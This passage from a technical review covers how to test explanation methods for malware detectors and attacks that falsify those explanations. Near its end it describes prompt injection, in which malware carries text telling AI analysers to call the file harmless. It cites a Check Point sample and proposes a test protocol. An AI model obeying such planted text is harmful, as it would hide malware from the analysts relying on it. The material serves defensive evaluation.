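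Voting also makes it harder to compare certified models with other detectors. Ponte and colleagues left the certified models in their benchmark on majority voting and couldn't set them to a 1% false positive rate, because changing the threshold might invalidate the certificate. Evaluations of certified models should therefore report the actual false positive rate, the recall, and the share of detected malware that the certificate covers.

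### Tests and common errors

| Test | Quantity to measure | Common error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection over time | Recall and false positive rate in each later period, at a threshold set beforehand | Splitting the data at random |
| Evasion | Share of detected malware that evades, at each budget and number of submissions | Reusing files made against another model |
| Hardening | Evasion by attacks and changes left out of the training | Testing only with the training attack |
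| Retraining | Recall and evasion after each update | Letting the defender adapt but not the attacker |
| Drift alarm | Share of malware that passes both the detector and the alarm | Testing the two separately |
| Poisoning | Extra evasion compared with the same trigger on a clean model | Crediting the poison with what the trigger does alone |
| Certificate | Share of detected malware covered, and the changes covered | Assuming that it covers every kind of change |

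## Checking explanations before any attack

A tester first measures detection without an attack, to avoid blaming the attacker for errors caused by drift. Explanations need a baseline for the same reason. When Warnecke and colleagues ran SHAP three times on the same Android apps, the lists of the ten most relevant features overlapped by only 26% on average. An overlap of 26% in a later attack test on that system would reflect only SHAP's randomness. Measures of change under attack, such as the Explainability Stability Index, are hard to interpret until the tester knows how much explanations change without an attack.

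An explanation can also be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. If it didn't list the features the detector relied on before the attack, an attacker who changes it is only replacing one incorrect explanation with another.

### Six criteria for explanation methods

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for judging explanation methods in security:

- **Descriptive accuracy** is the score that remains for the predicted class $c$ after the tester removes the $k$ most relevant features: $\mathrm{DA}_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$. A good explanation makes this score fall quickly.
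- **Descriptive sparsity** is high if only a few features get much relevance. After scaling the relevance scores to between −1 and 1, the tester counts the share that lies between $-r$ and $r$. If 90 of 100 features score between −0.1 and 0.1, this "mass around zero" is 0.9 at $r = 0.1$.
- **Completeness** means that the method gives a usable explanation for every possible input, including odd files that an attacker might submit.
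- **Stability** means that repeated runs give the same top features. The top-k overlap between any two runs must exceed $1 - \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$.
- **Efficiency** means that explanations arrive without delaying the expert's usual work.
- **Robustness** means that an attacker can't separate the explanation from the prediction by altering the input.

Evaluators have to judge accuracy and sparsity together, because a method can score well on accuracy by marking every feature as relevant, and on sparsity by returning a short list of meaningless features.

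### A deletion test with a control

Descriptive accuracy is a deletion test. Here is one with invented numbers, for an app that the detector flags at any score above 0.5:

| Features removed | Score | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | |
| The ten most relevant | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Ten at random | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Removing the top ten features changes the verdict and lowers the score eleven times as much as removing ten random ones. The random removal in the last row is the control, because some models' scores fall whenever an input loses any ten features. If random removal had lowered the score to 0.45, the drop to 0.40 would be almost no evidence that the explanation had found the important features. The random features must be ones that the app contains, because most of Drebin's 545,000 features are already 0 for any given app. A single draw can also include an important feature by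 chance, so the tester should average over many draws.

Repeating the test for one feature, two features and so on gives a curve, and a smaller area under it is better. The area is smaller when the method ranks the features in the correct order. If a second method listed the same ten features in reverse, the score would also end at 0.40 but would probably fall later, so the area would be larger. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the most relevant features first, so a larger area is better.

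Deletion tests can also underrate a correct explanation. Suppose a detector raises the score if an app has either the permission to send text messages or the call that sends them. If an app has both, removing one leaves the score unchanged, even though the model used it. Deletion tests also can't check the contributions that SHAP can assign to absent features, because a tester can't delete a feature the app doesn't have.

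Removing a feature can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, such as an app that sends text messages without the permission to do so. The score may then fall because the input is unusual, not because the feature is gone. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes one response, remove and retrain, in which the tester removes the features from the data and trains a new model on it. Such inputs are then no longer unusual for the model, but it isn't the model the explanation described, and it can learn to rely on the remaining features.

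The value that replaces a removed feature matters too. In tests on images, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacements that removed information most effectively also moved images away from the training data faster. Zero is the obvious replacement for binary features, but not for a file size or a proportion of bytes.

### Results on malware and vulnerabilities

Warnecke and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four neural networks. One network uses Drebin's features, one reads the raw bytecode of Android apps, and one detects malicious PDF files from 135 features. The fourth, VulDeePecker, detects vulnerabilities in source code. The six methods were LIME, SHAP, gradients, Integrated Gradients, LEMNA and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LEMNA, a black-box method designed for security, imitates the model with a mixture of linear models instead of a single one. LRP,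 a white-box method, passes the score back through the network, keeping the total the same at each layer.

| Method | Deletion area, Drebin features | Deletion area, bytecode | Deletion area, vulnerabilities | Top-10 overlap between runs, Drebin features | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.21 s |
| LEMNA | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 180 s |
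| SHAP | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 4.8 s |
| Gradients | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.005 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.3 s |
| LRP | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.05 s |

(Smaller deletion areas are better. The times are averages over all four systems.)

Plain gradients did nearly as well as Integrated Gradients on Drebin's features but far worse on bytecode, so a method that passes on one detector can fail on another. The three white-box methods are perfectly stable because they repeat a fixed calculation. On bytecode, the lists of the top 50 instructions from LIME, SHAP and LEMNA overlapped by 4% or less between runs. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered inputs per explanation. Using more would probably make both methods more stable but slower, so the results in the table depend on these settings as well as on the methods.

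Sparsity also varied widely between explanation methods. For a GoldDream app, LRP gave 14 bytecode instructions a relevance above 0.2, few enough for an analyst to check by hand, while LEMNA gave 2,048.

The completeness results matter for evasion because a Trojan that evades detection gets a benign verdict, and the explanation for that verdict may be empty even if nobody has tampered with it. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA learn from altered copies of an input, and some of those copies must get the opposite verdict. If at least 5% must do so, only 31% of the benign apps in the Drebin data qualify, because switching off features rarely makes a benign app look malicious, though it easily makes malware look benign. For one benign app, SHAP gave every feature a relevance of zero.

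Warnecke and colleagues judged robustness from the literature and did not test it. They gave all six methods the lowest robustness rating because other researchers had published attacks on them or on similar methods. They also noted that using those attacks directly on program code would probably break the code. They therefore based their recommendation of Integrated Gradients and LRP on the other five criteria.

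An outside auditor often can't use white-box methods. Warnecke and colleagues trained a substitute network on the original detector's predictions and explained the substitute with LRP. The substitute's top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70% on Drebin's features and 55% on PDF files, a higher overlap than with the black-box methods.

### Sanity checks on Android malware

*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) examined five black-box explanation methods (LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, Anchor and LORE) on five collections of Android malware. Anchor and LORE give their explanations as rules, such as "requests SEND_SMS and doesn't call getSubscriberId". The detectors were random forests with 295 features. On average, the similarity between the five methods' explanations of the same verdict was below 0.3. For one app, LIME counted the permission to read text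 messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against.

To test stability, Fan and colleagues trained nearly identical forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and compared the explanations. LIME and SHAP scored about 0.85, and LEMNA scored less than 0.4. LIME's overlap in the earlier table was only 0.48, although it came from repeated runs on one unchanged model, which ought to be an easier test. The forests' small set of 295 features may have helped, but it can't be the whole reason, because LIME reached only 0.45 on the PDF detector, which has 135 features. Stability figures are hard to compare without the explainer's settings.

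Fan and colleagues measure "robustness" by taking the average similarity between an app's explanation and those of other apps in the same malware family, then subtracting its average similarity to explanations of apps in other families. The measure doesn't involve an attacker. For GoldDream, LIME scored 0.768 − 0.205 = 0.563, while LEMNA scored 0.017, so its explanations barely distinguished the family. Such scores don't support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that small changes to an app could easily alter its explanation, because two GoldDream apps can differ in many features, and the model may have flagged them based on different ones.

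Fan and colleagues added a third measure, effectiveness, which is the share of verdicts that change after the tester flips the values of the top features. They added it because a useless explanation can be stable. For example, a program that listed SEND_SMS as the top reason for every app would never vary between runs. On the oldest malware collection, flipping LIME's top five features changed 71% of verdicts. Fan and colleagues compared the methods only with one another, so it isn't clear how many of those verdicts would have changed if the tester had flipped five random features instead.

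### What each similarity measure misses

All these results depend on how the tester compares two explanations. Top-k overlap looks only at which features are in the list. Spearman rank correlation compares the order of all $n$ features. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two explanations, and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Euclidean distance compares the relevance scores themselves: it is the square root of the summed squared differences. Take an invented explanation with six relevance scores, 0.40, 0.22, 0.20, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.01, and rank features by size regardless of sign:

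| Change | Top-3 overlap | Spearman | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third and fourth scores swap | 67% | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| First and third scores swap | 100% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| First score becomes −0.40 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| All scores double | 100% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The third row is the most serious for an analyst because the main reason for the verdict has become evidence against it, and neither overlap nor Spearman reflects the change. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes stricter versions of overlap that also require the same sign, the same rank or both. Cosine similarity, which *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses alongside two rank-based measures, falls to −0.12 in the third row. It stays at 1 in the last row because it ignores overall scale.

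Spearman correlation becomes less informative as the number of features grows. Suppose the top five of 100 features trade places with the next five. The top-5 overlap is zero, but the Spearman correlation is 0.998 because the other 90 features haven't moved. Conversely, random noise among irrelevant features can lower the correlation without changing the analyst's list.

Noise is a particular problem in tests that expect explanations to differ. One such test replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and checks that the explanation changes. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that, if the rankings in the two explanations aren't negatively related, their expected Spearman correlation is lowest when they are unrelated. A method that returns random noise would therefore pass the test.

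Measuring the distance between explanations can miss changes in the few top-ranked features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran SHAP on credit and health data. For one credit dataset, with three ways of sampling the background data, almost none of the changes in distance exceeded a randomised baseline. Changes in the top three features, however, exceeded their own randomised baseline in 10–65% of comparisons. With random sampling, the top feature stayed first only 70% of the time.

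Two random lists of $k$ features out of $n$ overlap by $k/n$ on average, which is 7% for ten of the PDF detector's 135 features but 50% for ten out of 20. Some researchers also report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. If two top-ten lists share five features, their overlap is 50% and their Jaccard index is 5/15, or 33%.

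### Accuracy, faithfulness and stability on malware images

A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, used eight methods to turn the first 50,176 bytes of each of 17,000 malicious files into images. They trained a neural network on each kind of image to tell 17 malware families apart. They then used Grad-CAM, an explanation method for image networks, to produce heatmaps of the regions that supported the true family.

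The study's faithfulness score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. To measure stability, the study added slight noise to each image and correlated the heatmaps from before and after.

| Image type | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Stability (Spearman) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy Hilbert | 0.688 | 0.121 | 0.818 |
| Bigram Polar | 0.609 | 0.229 | 0.687 |
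| Bigram Cartesian | 0.601 | 0.106 | 0.835 |
| Grayscale | 0.592 | 0.056 | 0.934 |
| Byteclass | 0.536 | 0.118 | 0.944 |
| HIT | 0.532 | 0.095 | 0.889 |
| Spiral | 0.489 | 0.081 | 0.547 |
| Byteclass Hilbert | 0.433 | 0.053 | 0.917 |

A different image type comes first in each column. Bigram Polar, which plots how often each pair of neighbouring bytes occurs, has the most faithful heatmaps, but they are nearly the least stable. Grayscale, which turns each byte into a pixel, has very stable heatmaps with low faithfulness. A heatmap that barely changes under noise can therefore miss the regions that the model relies on most. Some stable heatmaps are also relatively faithful, as Byteclass has the most stable ones and ranks third in faithfulness.

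The broader patterns that Bhavikatti and Stamp describe are weaker than they suggest. They write that accuracy and faithfulness don't align and that Bigram Polar ranks seventh in accuracy. Their own results put Bigram Polar second, and the rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness over the eight image types is 0.79. Part of that correlation may be automatic, because both curves track the model's confidence in the true family, and a more accurate model has more confidence to gain or lose. They also call the stability ranking nearly the inverse of the faithfulness ranking, but that correlation is only −0.33, which means little with eight points. The noise test is also flawed because the same change in pixels stands for different changes to the file in each image type.

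Some systems already treat a stable explanation as a sign that the verdict is reliable. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a framework for malware analysis from computer memory, handles files with unstable explanations differently. It first requires deletion tests, insertion tests or similar checks to validate stability as a sign of reliability.

### Explanations built on impossible inputs

Black-box methods explain a verdict by running the model on altered inputs, many of which could never exist. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects explanations of network traffic classifiers. In a real traffic record, the average packet length can't exceed the maximum, and TCP flags are zero for any other protocol. Standard LIME can generate records that break such rules.

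If an explanation method queries a model only on valid records, two models that produce the same outputs on all valid records provably get the same explanation. Without that restriction, the explanations can differ even when the models behave identically on all real traffic, because they also reflect how the models behave on invalid records, which no user will ever see.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built a version of LIME that draws the protocol and other discrete features from training data and then repairs each altered record to satisfy the rules. They compared it with standard LIME on four datasets and three kinds of model. In six of the twelve combinations, standard LIME gave the same top features on every run, but this apparent stability depended on how it chose its inputs. The new version's average Jaccard index in those six was 0.575, which for a single pair of lists means sharing about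 73% of the features.

Faithfulness also changed. They measured it by replacing top features with their average values and correlating the change in the score with the features' relevance. The correlation changed sign in five of the twelve cases. For the neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07, and Integrated Gradients dropped from second to third of four methods when they applied their rules to it.

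Replacing features with averages can itself create impossible records, so those figures don't show that repaired explanations are worse. The experiment changed the sampling and added repair at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. It also didn't measure how many of standard LIME's inputs broke the rules. The data are network records, but malware features have similar constraints. Before trusting a perfect stability score for an Android detector, a tester could check how many of the explainer's altered apps make calls without the permissions those calls need.

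### What counts as a correct explanation?

There is rarely a known right answer to compare an explanation with. An explanation can describe the malware correctly without reflecting how the model made its prediction. Warnecke and colleagues found that their PDF detector relied partly on the number of trailer sections in a document, which has little to do with security. An explanation that names this feature is faithful to the model, but an expert would call it implausible, and marking it down for that would penalise it for exposing a fault in the detector.

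Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose an automatic check of plausibility. They map the top features of a Windows file to behaviours in two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK and the Malware Behavior Catalog, and compare them with the behaviours that other tools have tagged in the file. The consistency score is

$$C = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

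where $A$ is the set of behaviours from the explanation and $B$ is the reference set. If the explanation points to three behaviours, the reference lists five and two match, the score is 4/8 = 0.5.

Such a score needs controls because much malware behaves alike. Alharbi and Syed plan to shuffle the mapping between features and behaviours, to try random attributions, and to give every file the same list of generally important features. If that fixed list scored as well as the individual explanations, those explanations would add nothing for the analyst. They also plan to report how many files can't be scored because none of their top features has a clear meaning. They published the design without results and state that agreement shows an explanation is plausible, not that it is correct.

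Reliable references for what malware does are scarce too. *A Multi-view Context-aware Approach to Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization* (2017) noted that the usual datasets label whole apps without saying where the malicious code is, and *MalLoc* (2025) still reported a lack of detailed labels. Researchers use several substitutes:

- The 2017 work used artificially generated malware in which the malicious classes were known, and *MalLoc* used a purpose-built app with three known malicious behaviours.
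- *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) relied on manual analysis of malware samples.
- *Malaika* (2026) used the documented behaviours of each app's family for 20 apps, because finding the behaviours of each app would have required expert reverse engineering. A particular app may lack some of its family's behaviours.
- *AsmRAG* (2026), a detector based on a language model, writes its explanations as text. An audit against source code found that 2.1% of the claims it checked were false.

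All of these provide a reference for what the malware does. A claim that a file decrypts its text strings can be true even if the detector ignored that behaviour.

Planting a backdoor in a model gives the tester something closer to a known correct explanation. *What Do You See?* (2020) trained image classifiers to misclassify any picture with a small trigger pattern, then checked whether explanations highlighted the trigger. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) extended the idea to invisible triggers. The tester knows the trigger caused the error because the model classifies the same picture correctly without it. But an explanation method that finds one dominant cause may still fail on an ordinary prediction that depends on dozens of weak features.

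A linear detector such as Drebin has known weights, so a tester can first try an explanation method on it and compare the result with those weights. Two correct methods can still disagree if they use different baselines.

Without a known answer, testers rely on faithfulness measures, which also disagree. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) found no pair of measures that correlated significantly on all the image models and datasets tested. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, and that measures differ in what they assume an explanation claims, which comparisons they use to check that claim, and how they combine the results. Testers can address this by writing down the claim before choosing a measure. If a triage screen states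 that the detector would not have flagged an app without the ten listed features, a deletion test checks exactly that claim, and the invented app whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.40 passes.

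## Testing whether a submitted file can falsify its own explanation

Testers of a malware scanner should start with attacks made through the submitted file, because these need no access to the training data, the model or the explanation software. Once testers know how accurate and repeatable the explanations are on unaltered files, they can alter the files and measure what changes.

### The attacker's objectives as formulas

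Let $x$ be a malicious file that the detector flags, so that $f(x) \ge t$. Let $A(x)$ be the set of altered files $\tilde{x}$ that the attacker can make from it, $h$ the explanation, $d$ a distance between explanations and $e^*$ an explanation the attacker would like the analyst to see. The three attacks that involve both outputs are then:

- Prediction-preserving: minimise $d(h(\tilde{x}), e^*)$ over $A(x)$, subject to $f(\tilde{x}) \ge t$.
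- Explanation-preserving: minimise $d(h(\tilde{x}), h(x))$ over $A(x)$, subject to $f(\tilde{x}) < t$.
- Dual: minimise $d(h(\tilde{x}), e^*)$ over $A(x)$, subject to $f(\tilde{x}) < t$.

Most attack software can't handle the condition on the verdict directly. It turns the condition into a penalty and minimises a weighted sum, which Noppel writes as

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{expl}}$$

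where $\gamma$ sets how much the explanation matters compared with the verdict. A poor choice of $L_{\text{pred}}$ can ruin the test. The obvious way to cause a wrong verdict is to maximise the model's error on the right one, but that error has no upper limit. The search keeps making the model more confident in its mistake and neglects the explanation. When Noppel ran a dual attack on image classifiers this way, it produced the chosen explanation for only 22.6% of images. Aiming for the most probable wrong class instead raised the figure to 99.3%, because the error measured against a chosen class can't fall below zero, and the search then turns to the explanation. For malware the chosen class is always "benign".

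The number of attack steps also affects the result. In Noppel's experiments, accuracy under attack stopped falling after relatively few steps, but the explanation needed at least 200 to settle, and the final tests used 500. A ten-step attack, like the one in the phishing and traffic study, could lower accuracy as much as a longer attack would, yet make explanations look harder to forge than they are.

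A tester has to hold different things fixed in each case, and each case needs its own control:

| Attack | Must stay the same | Must change | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction-preserving | The verdict on each file | The explanation, in the way the attacker wants | The unaltered file explained again, and a random change of the same size |
| Explanation-preserving | The explanation, within a stated limit | The verdict | An attack that ignores the explanation |
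| Dual | Neither output | Both | An attack that ignores the explanation |

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) makes a similar distinction in its catalogue of explanation measures. Some attacks only need to change one output, either the prediction or the explanation, while others must also limit changes to the other output.

In all three cases, the detector, its threshold and the explanation method's settings, including the baseline or background data, must stay the same. The method must also explain the same class each time. In the invented app with three features, sending text messages contributed 1.8 towards "malicious", which is the same as −1.8 towards "benign". If the software always explains its latest verdict, every sign flips when the verdict does, and the explanation seems to have changed completely even if the model weighs the features as before.

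### From images to time series

Researchers first worked out these attacks on images. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues made small changes to a picture that left the classifier's output almost the same but turned the explanation into a heatmap of their choice. This is a targeted prediction-preserving attack. They blamed the curvature of the model's score, and a function of one variable shows how that works:

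$$f(x) = x + 0.001\,\sin(1000x)$$

Suppose a model's score is $x + \sin(1000x)/1000$, so its gradient is $1 + \cos(1000x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.00314 changes the score by only 0.003, but the gradient falls from 2 to 0. An explanation based on the gradient would rate the feature as important at the first point and irrelevant at the second. Networks with thousands of inputs can have many such small oscillations, and an attacker who can slightly change every pixel has many ways to exploit them.

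*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang et al., 2020) presents ADV², an attack that makes an image classifier choose a particular wrong class while the explanation heatmap matches one the attacker chose, such as the original. When Noppel ran ADV² against classifiers explained with Grad-CAM, the classifiers assigned the attacker's class to 95.3% of images. The average distance to the target heatmap, a square, fell from 0.286 to 0.079.

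Later work has relaxed the attacker's requirements or moved to other kinds of data. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents a black-box attack that changes the explanation of an image's classification without changing the predicted class. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski) uses inaudible changes to distort a fake-speech detector's explanations while leaving its verdicts the same.

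*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (February 2026) covers signals such as heart recordings. Its explanation-preserving attack, TSEF, is designed to keep the explanation on the part of the signal that supported the correct classification. The attacker has white-box access and may change each value by up to a tenth of the signal's range.

An ordinary attack changes nearly every point a little. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this spreads relevance outside the intended region, and the total spread grows with the number of points outside it. TSEF therefore looks for a few connected stretches that matter most to both outputs, and changes only the rhythms and trends within them. The table gives results for two of the datasets, with explanations produced by TimeX++. AUPRC measures how well the highlighted points match the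 reference region, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Change to the signal | Artificial data: attacker's verdict | Artificial data: AUPRC | Heart recordings: attacker's verdict | Heart recordings: AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.4% | 0.786 | 9.3% | 0.636 |
| PGD (ignores the explanation) | 84.6% | 0.258 | 94.6% | 0.639 |
| ADV² | 79.5% | 0.617 | 93.5% | 0.705 |
| TSEF | 84.8% | 0.845 | 95.1% | 0.713 |

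On the artificial data, PGD badly distorts the explanation, so a monitor that looked for misplaced relevance might catch it. TSEF changes as many verdicts but leaves an explanation that fits the reference better than after harmless random changes. On the heart recordings, PGD isn't designed to preserve the explanation, yet it leaves the match as good as random changes do. A monitor would therefore have gained little from watching the explanation there, even before anyone designed a special attack. The PGD row is the control from the earlier table, and without it TSEF would be credited with stealth that PGD also achieves on these recordings.

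These results are averaged separately for each output, so they don't show how often both aims succeeded on the same signal. They also depend on the attacker being able to shift continuous values slightly, which isn't possible with an Android app's permissions.

### Two security studies that disagree

The research closest to malware detection has produced conflicting results. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) designed a black-box attack on gradient-based explanations and tested it on three security datasets in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*. They reported that the attack could mislead both the classifier and the explanation, or the explanation alone. When it targeted only the explanation, the lowest success rate they reported on Drebin data was 0.975, from 1,000 test samples.

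Mia and Pritom tried to reproduce Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack in October 2025 and mostly failed. No code had been published, so they rebuilt the attack from its description. The attack learns what the data and the explanations typically look like from a small sample, then searches for a small change that moves the explanation towards a target. They ran it on a small neural network for each of four tasks, with 50 samples per task. They counted an attempt as successful if the verdict stayed the same and the new explanation nearly matched the target (KL divergence below 0.05).

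| Task | Features the model reads | Of these, numerical | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing addresses | 19 | 9 | 0% |
| Network intrusion | 8 | 5 | 0% |
| Windows malware | 29 | 28 | 0% |
| Fraudulent online shops | 12 | 3 | 8% |

The 8% corresponds to four shops. In the one success shown in detail, the ranking of features hardly changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.975, unrelated to the success rate of 0.975 above). The attack had set the number of letters in that shop's domain name to a fractional value. The malware runs took 22 hours, or about 27 minutes per file.

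Small samples can't account for the gap. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, but not 97.5%.

The limits of tabular data don't fit the attack's failure, though they are a more plausible cause because security features often can't vary freely. The attack produced impossible values, like the fractional letters, so it had more freedom than a real attacker and still failed. A shortage of adjustable features doesn't fit either, because 28 of the 29 malware features were numerical and the attack succeeded only on the data with three numerical features.

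The number of features may also affect how easily an attacker can falsify an explanation. Drebin's data has hundreds of thousands of features, and many carry overlapping information, such as a permission and the calls that need it. Mia and Pritom removed features that correlated with one another above 0.35, which left 29 for malware. An attacker has fewer ways to move relevance from one feature to another when no two features carry much of the same information. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to run the same attack before and after removing the correlated features.

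A weak reimplementation is the hardest explanation to rule out. Mia and Pritom used different malware data, a different model and a demanding test of success, and they didn't first show that their version worked on Drebin. A tester who gets a success rate of zero needs such a positive control, a setting where the attack is known to work, to rule out a weak attack. The original figure is no more reliable until somebody reproduces it. Neither study settles how easily a malware author could forge an attribution this way.

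### A correlation that hides the top of the list

Mia and Pritom also tried a second attack through the input, which uses a genetic algorithm to change SHAP values. They call it data poisoning but classify it as an attack that alters the input. The attack barely changed the feature rankings. The correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.92 for a malicious file explained with SHAP, and between 0.95 and 1 in the other cases.

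Those correlations sound like clear failures, but a high correlation can hide a completely different top five, as in the earlier example with 100 features. With 29 features, swapping the top five with the next five gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10 \times 5^2}{29 \times (29^2 - 1)} = 0.938$$

That is still higher than the correlation of 0.92 from the attack. In the malware example, Mia and Pritom report that mainly low-ranked features moved, and only to neighbouring positions, so the attack did fail, but the correlation alone wouldn't have shown this. They set out to play down one feature, so checking whether it left the top of the list would have been a more direct measure.

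Mia and Pritom also tested less extensively on neural networks, whose explanations take longer to compute, running the algorithm for only 20 rounds instead of the 500 they used on linear and tree models.

### Attacks from inside the system did better

In each of the other four attacks in the comparison, the attacker runs the model or the audit and tries to hide the influence of one sensitive feature.

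| Attack | What the attacker controls | Example result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output shuffling | The model's outputs | The second most important feature fell to the bottom in one of three variants |
| Scaffolding | The model that answers the explanation method's queries | The third most important feature dropped out of LIME's plot |
| Makrut | The model's weights | The top feature's relevance fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and it dropped to third |
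| Biased sampling | SHAP's background data | The feature's contribution changed sign |

Mia and Pritom conclude that these four are highly effective and that the two input attacks are the least effective. That order is plausible, because someone who controls the model or the background data can change how every file is explained, while a malware author has to work through one file at a time. But the two groups faced different tests, and lowering one feature in a ranking is much easier than making a whole explanation match a target to within 0.05. The input attacks might have succeeded more often if they had only had to push one feature down. A fair comparison would give both groups the same goal on the same files, such as removing the server's address from the top five features.

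A malware author usually lacks the model's weights as well, and a file made against a substitute model may not work on the real one. Noppel tested this with image classifiers that shared the same design and training data. On the model it was made for, a prediction-preserving attack reduced the distance between the Grad-CAM heatmap and its target from 0.286 to 0.056. On the other two models the distance was 0.273, so almost all of the effect disappeared. ADV²'s success rate at forcing the attacker's chosen verdict also fell, from 95.3% to 15.8% (10% of the images were in the attacker's class to begin with). Noppel didn't optimise the attacks to transfer, and doing so might make them more effective. Still, a test that gives the attacker white-box access measures the worst case, and its report should include a second figure for files made against a substitute.

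### Changing the reasons without a clever attack

All of these attacks search for inputs on which the explanation method fails. A malware author can sometimes get the same practical result without searching, because the author chose the features that appear in the explanation. The second feature in Drebin's explanation for flagging GoldDream was the server address lebar.gicp.net, with a weight of 0.93. If a new version of the Trojan used a server that didn't appear in the training data, its address would have no weight. The total for the five main features would fall from 3.67 to 2.74, still well above the earlier example's threshold of 1, but the explanation would no longer contain an address to block.

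That explanation is accurate, because the detector didn't use the new address. The same applies if an attacker adds features with larger weights that push the server's address off the list, as in the monotone detector example. The list still correctly names what the detector relied on.

A deletion test on the altered file can distinguish these cases. If removing the listed features lowers the score much more than removing random ones, the explanation is still faithful and the fault lies in the detector, which gives weight to features that an attacker can freely add. If it doesn't, the attack has made the explanation method produce a false explanation, and choosing another method may help. A developer can't tell whether to repair the detector or the explanation method from a report that gives only the change in the top five features.

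Noppel suggests using such tests as a defence in daily operation, since a forged explanation should score badly on descriptive accuracy. It is an open question whether this would work on single files. Researchers designed the measure to compare explanation methods by averaging over many inputs, and an attacker who knew about the check could try to pass it.

### When a language model writes the explanation

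A language model that explains a file usually reads parts of it, such as decompiled code, comments and text strings, all of which the attacker wrote. The attacker can therefore use text in the file to instruct the model to ignore its task or describe the program as harmless, which is known as prompt injection. An attribution method doesn't have a comparable weakness, because it treats a string as a feature and never follows instructions in it.

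Malware authors have already tried to mislead AI analysis with text placed in their files. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a Windows malware prototype, uploaded to VirusTotal, that contained a message telling any AI system analysing it to report finding no malware. Check Point tested the sample on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. In December 2025, Koi Security described a malicious software package for JavaScript developers that included a line of text with no function in the program, assuring readers that the code was legitimate.

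These cases show intent, and Check Point's test adds two failures, but they don't give a success rate. Newer models, different wording or a different analysis tool could change the outcome in either direction. The cases also mainly target the verdict. Mia and Pritom suggest future research on the manipulation of explanations written by language models.

The three attack types apply here too, but a language model may produce the score and the explanation in one piece of text, whereas a conventional detector computes the score first and the explanation afterwards. A single injected sentence could therefore achieve a dual attack. It would be harder to notice a prediction-preserving attack, in which the model still labels the file malicious but leaves out the theft of text messages or names the wrong server.

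Systems that use a language model only to put attributions into words are also vulnerable. Drebin's features include the names of an app's components and the network addresses in its code, and the attacker chooses both. If one of these strings ranks high enough to be passed to the language model, the model's prompt will contain text written by the attacker. A monitor that checks attributions would not detect this, because the attribution would be correct.

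To measure the risk, a tester could take files whose behaviour is known and prepare three versions of each: one unaltered, one with neutral text added, and one with text that tries to steer the model. The neutral version matters because extra text may make an explanation worse simply by distracting the model. Here is an invented result for 100 files with five known behaviours each:

| Version | Verdict "malicious" | Behaviours reported, of 500 | False claims |
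| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 96 | 410 | 2% |
| Neutral text | 95 | 400 | 2% |
| Steering text | 93 | 290 | 9% |

The steering text hardly changes the verdicts, but the explanations leave out 110 more behaviours than with neutral text, and false claims rise from 2% to 9%. The starting rate of 2% is realistic, since the audit of AsmRAG found that 2.1% of its claims were false without any attack. Because a language model can answer differently each time, the tester should run every version of the file several times. The results apply only to the model version tested, so an operator who switches models needs to repeat the test.

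### Adversarial training

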